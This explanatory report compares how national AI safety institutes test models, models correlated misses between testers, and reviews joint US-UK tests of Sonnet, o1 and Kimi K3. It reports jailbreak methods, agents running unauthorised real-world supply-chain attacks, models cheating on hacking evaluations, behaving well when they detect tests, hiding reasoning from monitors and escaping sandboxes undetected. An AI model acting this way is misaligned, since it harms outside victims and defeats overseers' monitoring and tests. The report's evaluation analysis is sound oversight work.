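# Safety testing of AI models by several governments compared with one national institute

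## Which governments test AI models, and what do they test?

Several governments have teams that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often before public release. The two best-known teams are British and American. Japan, Canada, Singapore and a few other countries have their own, and the European Union does this work through an office of the European Commission. All of them can be called "national institutes", whatever their official names. They often test the same models because only a few companies build the most capable ones.

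Most of those companies have their headquarters in the United States. This makes it the host state for most leading models, meaning the country where the developer is based and whose law binds the developer most directly. Other governments have less power over the companies, even as the same models spread through their economies. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made this point in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), noting that American and Chinese firms develop most of the most advanced models and that UK jurisdiction does not reach them. If the American institute already tests the American models, a second or third government that also tests them may find dangers the Americans missed, or it may spend its money repeating their work.

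A national institute is mainly a laboratory. Its staff obtain a model, test it, tell the developer about the weaknesses they find, and brief their own ministers and security agencies. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), British testers examine models before and after release and work with the companies to strengthen the models' protections. Governments value tests before public release, called pre-deployment tests, because the developer can still fix the model or hold it back before anyone outside has used it.

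### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do, on the assumption that someone wants to use it for harm. Hacking is the easiest example. Testers build an imitation computer network, instruct the model to break in and record how far it gets. When the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, the model became the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, as UK AISI reported. Biology and chemistry are harder, since nobody wants to let a model make a real pathogen. One substitute is to measure "uplift", the improvement in people's performance at a task when they have the model's help. The American institute issued draft guidance on such studies in November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence",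 the current US administration's term for AI.)

A capability score depends on the tester as well as the model. Elicitation means prompting and equipping a model so that a test shows its full ability, and a tester who does it badly will underrate the model. The computing power a tester allows also matters. UK AISI found that raising the usual cap on how much an AI agent may use changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and how fast the field seemed to be advancing.

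A safeguard test checks whether a user can get around a model's protections. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. The tester acts as an attacker, asking for something like instructions for making a nerve agent. If the model refuses, the tester rewords or disguises the request until the model helps or the tester gives up. An input that gets through is a jailbreak, and one that works on most requests in a field is a universal jailbreak. In February 2026, UK AISI published an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so this testing no longer relies only on prompts written by hand.

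The remaining kind of test checks whether a model acts against its instructions, or beyond them, when no attacker is involved. Testers give an AI agent an ordinary job in a simulated workplace and watch for steps that nobody authorised. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity in such simulations more often than the company's earlier models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through something they already trust, typically by tampering with software they install.

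In practice the kinds of test overlap, and a test of skill can also show whether a model obeys instructions. During a routine hacking test in 2026, UK AISI discovered that its AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test. Its later inquiry examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for. The institute also found cheating in all its hacking evaluations, which makes the scores harder to interpret because a model that passes by cheating may not have shown the skill being tested.

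### The testers and their names

The British institute is the best-funded national institute for which a budget is public here alongside its American counterpart's.

The UK's AI Safety Institute was established in November 2023, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and "UK AISI" here refers to it under both names. By its own account, it has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public supercomputers. Several of its leaders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. According to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the science and technology department, UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

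The American institute has had three names in about three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which grew out of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to NIST. By 12 October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). UK AISI and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) both used the new name that day. The wording follows an executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. NASA also retitled an old explainer, Friesen (2024), *What is Super Intelligence?*, to match the order. Most of the institute's published tests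 and agreements date from before the latest change and carry the name CAISI.

CAISI is much smaller than UK AISI. Its allocation is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In November 2026 it had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. This total isn't directly comparable with UK AISI's 30, which counts models, because a tester can evaluate one model several times. CAISI can also draw on evaluators from other parts of the US government, so its budget understates the expertise available to it.

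Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members use the Network to compare methods and run joint exercises, and it completed its first guidance on good testing practice in July 2026. Members also make bilateral agreements with each other and with other governments. UK AISI announced a partnership with the Australian institute in May 2026 and, in June, a joint statement with Germany, which has no separate seat in the Network.

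The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to help apply the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Office is therefore part of a regulator, while the British and American institutes are advisory bodies that do research and testing.

### How a tester gets hold of a model

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone with enough computing power can run and test it without the developer's cooperation. CAISI has tested several Chinese models of this kind, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private, so governments usually need the developer's cooperation to test an American company's model.

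The British and American institutes built that cooperation in stages. In April 2024 they signed a partnership to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the US institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work closely with its British partner in giving the companies feedback, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In May 2026 CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers it had arrangements with to five. By then it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. UK AISI has its own agreements with the major companies,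 and announced one with Microsoft the same day CAISI did.

In August 2026 the White House added a framework for testing, before release, whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. President Trump had ordered it in June, and officials finished it a few weeks after rogue AI agents broke into real companies. This framework is also voluntary, and the government invites the models' developers to take part (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*).

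Voluntary access can still be extensive. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This helps evaluators test capabilities, because they learn little about whether a model can do a task if it refuses to try. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where evaluators can use secret knowledge of weapons or of hostile states' methods. UK AISI says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. In 2026, with frontier developers' permission, it attacked the internal systems they use to monitor their own AI, to find weaknesses.

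Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that UK AISI relies on goodwill, which wavered in September 2026, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The British regained access after 17 days.

Neither institute can block a release. The parliamentary committee listed the missing power to restrict or halt deployment among ten gaps in the British framework. UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to mandate requirements for developers. NIST describes the purpose of the American institute's agreements with companies as "voluntary product improvements". The American institute also had no law establishing it in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to provide one, according to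 Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Both institutes can still influence developers, because a developer that learns of a serious flaw from a government tester has good reasons to fix it, including the prospect of having to explain later why it did not.

The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). Article 92 of the AI Act allows it to request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. But the value of these powers depends on the skill of the evaluators, and a developer under investigation may volunteer less information than one helping a friendly laboratory.

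### What an extra government could bring

A second government that tests a model after the American institute might contribute more hours of testing, a different method or a different national interest.

With more hours, testers can do more of the same work, such as attempting more jailbreaks, repeating a hacking task more times, and reading more transcripts. This can reveal real dangers, since some flaws appear only once in many tries. The United States could add these hours without help from other countries by increasing CAISI's budget, which at $10 million a year has plenty of room to grow.

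A second institute may test models differently from the first. It may build long attack simulations where the first sets short puzzles, or have specialists in a field the first has neglected. This benefit comes from the difference between the two institutes, so giving the first more money would not automatically provide it.

One benefit of testing by a second government depends on its having different national interests, which affect what it wants to know and what it is willing to say. The host state gains jobs, tax revenue and strategic influence from its AI companies, which gives it some reason to go easy on them. A foreign government may bear a model's risks without getting much of the profit, but it is not necessarily more impartial, since it may have rival companies of its own to promote.

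Institutes in different countries do not necessarily differ in either way. Several national institutes, along with evaluators in the United States, use Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI wrote and released for free. Shared tools make results easier to compare and save everyone money, but they also make two governments more likely to overlook the same problem. If a second institute runs the same tests in the same way, for a government that wants the same answers, it adds only more hours of testing.

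## When does a second tester find what the first one missed?

A second tester adds something only when it catches a danger that the first one missed. How often that happens depends on the second tester's skill and on whether the two tend to overlook the same things. If they do, even a very good second tester can add much less. Engineers who build safety-critical software have studied this problem since the 1980s, and much of what they learned applies to AI testing.

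### The arithmetic of two testers

A danger here means a harmful ability or flaw that a perfect test would reveal. A tester's miss rate is the share of a model's dangers that the tester fails to find. If a model has 100 dangers, a tester with a miss rate of 0.3 finds 70 and misses 30.

Now add another tester, and write q1 and q2 for the two miss rates. If the misses are independent, a danger that escaped one tester is no more likely than any other danger to escape the other. The share that both miss is then

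q1 × q2

If two testers each miss 30 of 100 dangers, and their misses are independent, both will miss 9 of them (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). The second tester's added detection is the other 21 dangers that the first one missed.

If the testers tend to miss the same dangers, the share that both miss rises to

q1q2 + ρ√(q1(1 − q1)q2(1 − q2))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two testers' misses. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when two equally good testers miss exactly the same dangers. At ρ = 0.5 the extra term is 0.5 × 0.21, or 0.105. Now 19.5 dangers get past both testers, and the second tester, though as skilled as before, finds only 10.5 that the first missed instead of 21.

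For two testers with the same miss rate q, the added detection simplifies to q(1 − q)(1 − ρ), so the benefit falls linearly as the correlation ρ rises. The benefit is also small if the first tester is excellent. With miss rates of 0.05, even an independent second tester adds fewer than 5 dangers in 100. The formula gives every danger equal weight, but some are more serious than others, so a government might still want to find the few extra dangers if one of them could be a route to a biological weapon.

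A government could instead try to improve a single institute. Cutting its miss rate from 0.3 to 0.195 would match what a second tester adds at ρ = 0.5. Matching an independent second tester would mean cutting it to 0.09, and later improvements tend to be harder. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes this pattern in ordinary debugging, where programmers find the most frequent faults early and the rare ones remain. It cites data on large IBM systems in which a third of the discovered faults were so rare that each appeared only about once in 5,000 years. More hours of the same testing will find few such faults.

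### Why separate teams make the same mistakes

N-version programming is a software method built on the hope that teams working separately will make independent mistakes. Several teams write the same program, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the method to 1978. The expense mostly confined it to safety-critical systems, though cheap AI-written code has recently revived interest.

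Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why the hope was misplaced. Their model gives each input to a program a difficulty, which is the share of programmers whose version would get that input wrong. It then picks two programmers at random. On any one input the two versions fail independently. Across all inputs, though, the chance that both fail is

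(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The squared term is the chance that the programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Real tasks have easy and hard parts, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

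According to Littlewood and colleagues, one program's failure suggests that the input was hard, and a hard input is more likely to make another program fail too, even if the teams that wrote them had no contact. In one of their toy examples, two programs that each fail 0.58% of the time fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

A second tester finds fewer of the dangers the first one missed when some dangers are hard for both. Suppose that half of a model's 100 dangers are easy, with a miss rate of 0.1 for any competent tester, and half are hard, with a miss rate of 0.5. Each tester misses 30 on average. Two independent testers both miss an average of 0.5 easy dangers (50 × 0.01) and 12.5 hard ones (50 × 0.25), or 13 in total. If every danger had a miss rate of 0.3, they would both miss 9.

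Adding more versions or testers reduces the problem slowly. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, each program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and the designers want the majority vote to fail less than once in a billion. If the programs failed independently, five versions would be enough, but the designers actually need seventeen. Adding testers doesn't help at all when a danger is so hard to find that everyone misses it.

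### An experiment with 27 programs

Theory could not show how large the effect was in practice. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Students could consult textbooks but could not discuss the project with each other. Before entering the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 test cases, because a shared set might have removed mistakes that the programs had in common.

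The experiment produced 27 programs, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. The experimenters ran each one on a million random inputs and compared its answers with those of another, heavily tested program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

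Distance between the teams did not prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. By chance, the two would be expected to fail together less than once. Some of the shared mistakes came from a weak grasp of geometry. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student handled one arrangement of the points and forgot another. Experience also gave little protection, as the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other students' work.

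The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and three former students argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, and that the UCLA work had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs that had reached the same conclusion as theirs, and whose research team included one of the critics, John Kelly.

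Knight and Leveson had the stronger case that failures are not independent, though they cautioned that they had studied one small problem and that the result might not extend to others. Extra versions can still help. Littlewood and colleagues note that when researchers combined the 27 programs into every possible group of three and let each group vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. Some groups, however, were less reliable than some single programs.

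A single tester's discovery is enough to put a danger on the record, whereas in a vote among programs, two wrong ones can outvote a right one. Testers are therefore more like a nuclear plant's two separate shutdown systems, either of which can stop the reactor. The protection those systems provide depends on how often both fail together.

### Testers who differ on purpose

If teams working separately tend to make the same mistakes, their managers can require them to use different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the earlier model to this case. Each input has two difficulties, one for each method. The chance that both versions fail is the product of the two average difficulties plus the covariance of the difficulties, which measures whether the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. If inputs that are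 hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

In the same example of 100 dangers, tester A now has a miss rate of 0.5 on half of them and 0.1 on the other half, and tester B's rates are reversed. Each tester still misses 30, but the chance that both miss any given danger is 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05, so both miss only 5. Two independent testers would both miss 9, and two testers with the same weaknesses would both miss 13. An institute that runs long hacking simulations and one whose chemists question the model in a classified setting might come close to this pattern.

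The result shows that two methods can have opposite weaknesses, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a given pair does. Testers can use two tests that look quite different and still fail in the same places. Knight and Leveson, for instance, found that when programs failed together, many of the faults responsible seemed unrelated and were in different parts of the programs.

Separation also has a drawback. Airbus required diverse methods for the A320's flight control software. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that catches errors in the requirements. Two national institutes that stopped talking to keep their methods distinct would have a similar problem, since each would have to learn from scratch what the other already knew.

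### Estimating what both testers missed

Two testers can use their records to estimate how much they have both missed, provided that each writes down its findings before seeing the other's. Suppose one tester finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The second tester found 6 of the first tester's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 10 flaws are half of the total, the total is 20:

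12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the testers have found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6), which leaves an estimated 4 unfound. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish are in the next catch.

The estimate assumes that the two testers' misses are independent. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the flaws they both find are disproportionately the easy ones. The second tester then finds a larger share of the flaws the first one found than of the rest, so the estimated total is too low. The table applies the method to the cases above, with 100 real dangers and two testers who each miss 30.

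| Relation between the testers | Added detection | Dangers both miss | Estimate of what both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite weaknesses | 25 | 5 | 13.9 |
| Independent | 21 | 9 | 9 |
| Same weaknesses | 17 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 1.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the two testers together miss nearly 20 dangers, but the estimate of how many remain is only about 2. A large overlap between two institutes' findings is therefore hard to interpret, because it could mean that they found nearly everything or that they looked in the same places.

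Small numbers make the estimate even less reliable. If the testers in the first example had 5 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24, and the estimated number still unfound would rise from 4 to 7. Someone also has to decide whether two reports describe the same flaw, which is often a matter of judgement with jailbreaks.

### What national institutes have in common

There seems to be no published value of ρ for any pair of national institutes. The next best evidence is what two institutes share.

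The joint US-UK tests of 2024 used some public benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that anyone can run. If a benchmark leaves out a danger, every institute that relies on it has the same gap. Sharing the Inspect software is less likely to create shared gaps, because two institutes can run very different tests on it. They could still share a faulty scoring rule, or a default setting that stops an agent before it shows what it can do.

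In June 2026 UK AISI released more of its evaluation software, so institutes' tools are likely to overlap more. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a related trade-off in programming, where debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. A small institute that misses a large share of dangers probably still benefits from borrowing good tools. Two strong institutes that already find most of the easy dangers have less to gain from borrowing each other's.

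Whether a second tester finds more also depends on when it tests. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for developers and others, reports in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that arose much earlier in development, including one involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the developers with the same access as employees. It hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute. If two governments receive only the finished model, both will miss whatever went wrong earlier.

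The developer's briefing can have a similar effect. A good briefing saves testers time by describing the model's abilities and known weaknesses, but it also directs every institute's attention to the same areas. An institute with two weeks of access will reasonably start where the developer suggests and may not have time to test much else.

Late access and a common briefing probably do more than shared software to make testers miss the same problems. An institute can write a new test at any time, but it cannot test a version of the model it never received.

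### Models that recognise tests

Two testers can also miss the same problem because of how the model responds to being tested. Recent models can often distinguish tests from real use, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. For example, a test set in a fictional company with a handful of employees and an unguarded password does not look much like real work. If a model behaves well whenever it detects such signs, two institutes with different staff and software can both wrongly conclude that it would behave well in real use.

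Suppose a model hides 20 of its 100 dangers whenever it recognises a test, and each tester misses one in eight of the other 80. Each tester misses 30 in all, as before. Two testers together miss a little over 21, and adding more testers of the same kind can never bring the number below 20. The overlap method would estimate the total at 80, because no tester finds the hidden dangers.

Models now often recognise that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

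A model that suspects it is being tested may behave no differently, so it is more useful to measure how often the suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reviews Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit's transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimated the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because a tester would need both to correct its results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more prevalent than the company believed.

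One defence is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, since the model may mention there that it suspects a test or plans to hide something. This defence is weakening. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts and warned that the means of overseeing AI were likely to erode. By December, several of the properties that overseers rely on were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected, according to the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

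The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), gives some of the British figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at omitting specified content from their written reasoning when testers told them to, but struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The report gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use.

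UK AISI also told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. The experiment shows that a tester who sees only a model's actions now misses more escapes than before, and a foreign tester who sees only the same actions would miss them too. It does not show that models routinely slip past monitors in real use, because testers had switched off the model's safeguards and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

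A second institute can reduce this problem if its tests look different to the model. It might build tasks from records of real use or examine the model's internal activity as well as its words.

A second tester can also challenge the explanation for a result. After Mythos 5 attacked a real developer during a British test, Anthropic and UK AISI both found it the most aggressive of the models they examined. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. More runs of the same test cannot settle this, since the models would behave well in either case. But the disagreement shows that the good results have two possible explanations, which a developer working alone might not have disclosed.

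### More testers, more false alarms

Testers also report dangers that are not real. Suppose each of two independent testers wrongly flags 10 out of 100 harmless models. If either tester can trigger action, 19 harmless models face delay instead of 10. If the testers' errors are correlated at ρ = 0.5, the number falls to 14.5, because they often flag the same harmless model.

Requiring both testers to agree would cut false alarms to 1 in 100 if their errors are independent, but more dangers would be missed. Two independent testers with miss rates of 0.3 would both find only 49 dangers in 100, so the rule would miss 51, compared with 30 for a single tester. A government that adds a second tester to catch more dangers therefore has to let either one raise the alarm and accept more false alarms.

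Whether false alarms are tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. Knight and Leveson describe a railway control system near Gothenburg in which two programs ran side by side and any disagreement between them turned the signals red. A stopped train is usually safe and soon moves again. An alarm about an AI model can delay its release by weeks, and developers who cooperate voluntarily may lose patience with testers who are often wrong.

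It can also be hard to say what counts as a false alarm. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the Mythos 5 attack in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people, which could lead a tester to dismiss the attack as play-acting. But the model also attacked frequently in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model seems to believe that nothing is real.

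A sensible compromise is for each institute to check any danger the other reports, with release delayed only if the problem looks severe or the check confirms it. The checking institute should use its own test and scoring, because rerunning the same code would reproduce any software error behind a false result.

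## What did the joint US-UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 add?

The American and British institutes have published joint tests of three named models. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both before release. In July 2026 they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3, just after its release. The 2024 reports are especially useful because they show which institute ran each test. A few findings came from only one institute, mostly because the two tested different things. Where both measured the same ability, they sometimes ranked the models differently, usually on samples too small to show which ranking was right.

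### How the institutes split the work in 2024

According to their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests of the upgraded Sonnet and worked together on methods and on interpreting the results. They used the same arrangement for o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Both times they had access for a limited period and gave the developer their initial findings before release. Neither report mentions any change Anthropic or OpenAI made in response.

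The institutes tested both models' skills in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They also attacked Sonnet's safeguards, but not o1's.

US AISI relied on public benchmarks. It tested hacking with Cybench, a set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from four professional-level competitions. In each challenge, the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text, which a computer can check. It tested biology with LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on practical research tasks such as reading DNA sequences and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. It tested AI development with MLAgentBench, in which an AI agent tries to make a machine-learning program better or faster.

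UK AISI's staff and outside experts had privately developed 32 of its 47 hacking challenges, and the other 15 came from a public competition. A model may have seen public challenges and their solutions during training, which would inflate its score. UK AISI could check for this by comparing results on the two groups. The new Sonnet did slightly worse on the private challenges, but the institute found some evidence that earlier exposure to the public ones did not account for its overall conclusions. US AISI could not make this comparison because all its hacking challenges were public.

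The British tests of software skills were less distinctive, because UK AISI adapted just over half of the groups of tasks from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

UK AISI also had people work with Sonnet on three hacking tasks that it had failed alone. They gave it hints, corrected its steps or helped when it got stuck, but it still failed all three. In one task it could not write a working exploit, code that takes advantage of a security flaw, even after a tester supplied the strategy and part of the code. In another it found two of the three flaws but could not exploit the most important one. An automated test would have recorded the three failures but would not have shown that human help made so little difference.

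UK AISI wrote that it would have needed more time for this kind of probing of o1. The Americans instead brought in specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, who joined US AISI's own experts in reading transcripts of the models' attempts. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the models did well or badly. The report does not include these opinions, so it is unclear whether the agencies noticed anything that the scores did not show.

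### Why the hacking scores disagreed

Both institutes measured hacking ability by Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. UK AISI grouped its tasks by the skill they required. The easiest level was for "technical non-experts", such as software engineers who know little about security, and the next was for "apprentices" with one to three years of security experience.

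| Test | Model tested | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| New Sonnet, US, 40 tasks | 32.5% | 35% |
| New Sonnet, UK, non-expert tasks | 90% | 82% |
| New Sonnet, UK, apprentice tasks | 36% | 29% |
| o1, US, 40 tasks | 45% | 35% |
| o1, UK, non-expert tasks | 79% | 90% |
| o1, UK, apprentice tasks | 46% | 46% |

The new Sonnet did slightly worse than the best comparison model in the American test and better than it in the British one. By contrast, o1 had a clear lead in the American test, but in the British test it was no better than the new Sonnet at one level and worse at the other.

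For Sonnet, the disagreement is very small when counted in tasks rather than percentages. The new Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 American tasks. The old Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview each solved 14, but both solved the extra task in only one of ten attempts. Averaged over all attempts, the new Sonnet was slightly ahead, at 26.5% against 25.8% for o1-preview and 25.3% for the old Sonnet. US AISI considered the differences smaller than its measurement error. In the British tests, the gap at apprentice level was also one task, 5 of 14 against 4.

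The choice of comparison models does not explain the disagreement. UK AISI did not compare Sonnet's hacking with o1-preview's, but the Americans would have reported the same 35% without o1-preview, because the old Sonnet also solved 14 tasks.

Both institutes retested some of the same models in December, which gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary between tests. On Cybench, the new Sonnet solved 14 tasks and the old one 13, reversing their earlier order. On the British apprentice tasks, the new Sonnet's score rose from 36% to 46%, which is consistent with solving 5 of 14 tasks the first time and 6 of 13 the second. Its MLAgentBench score fell from 57% to 49%, even though US AISI had raised the number of messages an agent could use. A difference of one or two tasks between the institutes is therefore weak evidence that one found something the other missed.

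The institutes did agree that Sonnet could do simple hacking but failed most of the harder tasks. Every Cybench task it solved had taken the fastest human team 75 minutes or less, while the slowest tasks in the set had taken many hours. In the British tests, its score fell from 90% at the lowest difficulty level to 36% at the next. A government that read only one institute's results would have reached much the same view of the risk.

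### The case for a real difference with o1

The American result for o1 is harder to attribute to chance. o1 solved 18 Cybench tasks, including every task that any comparison model solved and three cryptography tasks that none of them did. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts, while every other model failed it ten times, so o1 almost certainly had an ability there that the others lacked.

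The evidence that o1 is better at hacking in general is weaker. o1 and the new Sonnet differed on four Cybench tasks, and o1 did better on all four. If the models were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance of all four tasks favouring the same model.

UK AISI found no sign of o1's advantage. On its tasks for finding and exploiting security flaws, o1 solved none that all the other models had failed. UK AISI grouped its tasks by skills such as finding flaws and attacking networks, with no separate category for cryptography, so an improvement confined to cryptography could have little effect on its scores.

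Faults in the early version of o1 may also have affected the comparison, because it had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. Both institutes adjusted their testing software to help it recover from errors. If one institute's adjustments worked better, their scores would differ for reasons unrelated to o1's hacking skill. Both also warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. In one British exercise, where agents had to cope with tools that might be faulty, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and o1-preview in 73%, a difference that may reflect the same trouble.

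The o1 report also gives two different scores for o1 on the British apprentice tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. Passing 6 of the 13 tasks would give 46%, but no whole number of tasks gives 36%. Since 36% is also o1's score on a subset of these tasks, it looks like a copying error. With so few tasks, an error like this matters more than many of the differences between models.

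The cryptography result is the clearest case in either report of one institute detecting something the other missed. Because the finding came from the US institute, in the host state, it shows that Britain would have missed something by testing alone, but not that a foreign government caught something the Americans had missed.

The best counterexample came from UK AISI's extra testing of o1-preview, which found that the model could warn users when a hacking technique might trigger a security alert and advise them on how to avoid the alert. The institute thought o1 could probably do the same. The Cybench score records only whether the model found the hidden text, so it could not show this ability, though staying undetected can matter as much to a real attacker as getting in.

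Neither institute tested whether the models could automate social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access. Both also named two more topics for future work: gathering public information about a target, and attacking Active Directory, the Microsoft system that many organisations use to manage accounts. Both institutes knew about these shared gaps. A third tester that covered social engineering would probably have added more than one that ran another set of capture-the-flag challenges.

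### Software and AI development

The other automated tests gave similarly mixed results. MLAgentBench scores an unimproved program at 0% and the best human improvement at 100%. The new Sonnet scored 57%, compared with 48% for the best comparison model, but US AISI did not find a statistically significant gain over the old Sonnet. UK AISI found almost no difference in software engineering (66% against 64%) but a larger gain in general reasoning (47% against 35%). The reasoning tasks included finding information and interpreting data. US AISI had no comparable test.

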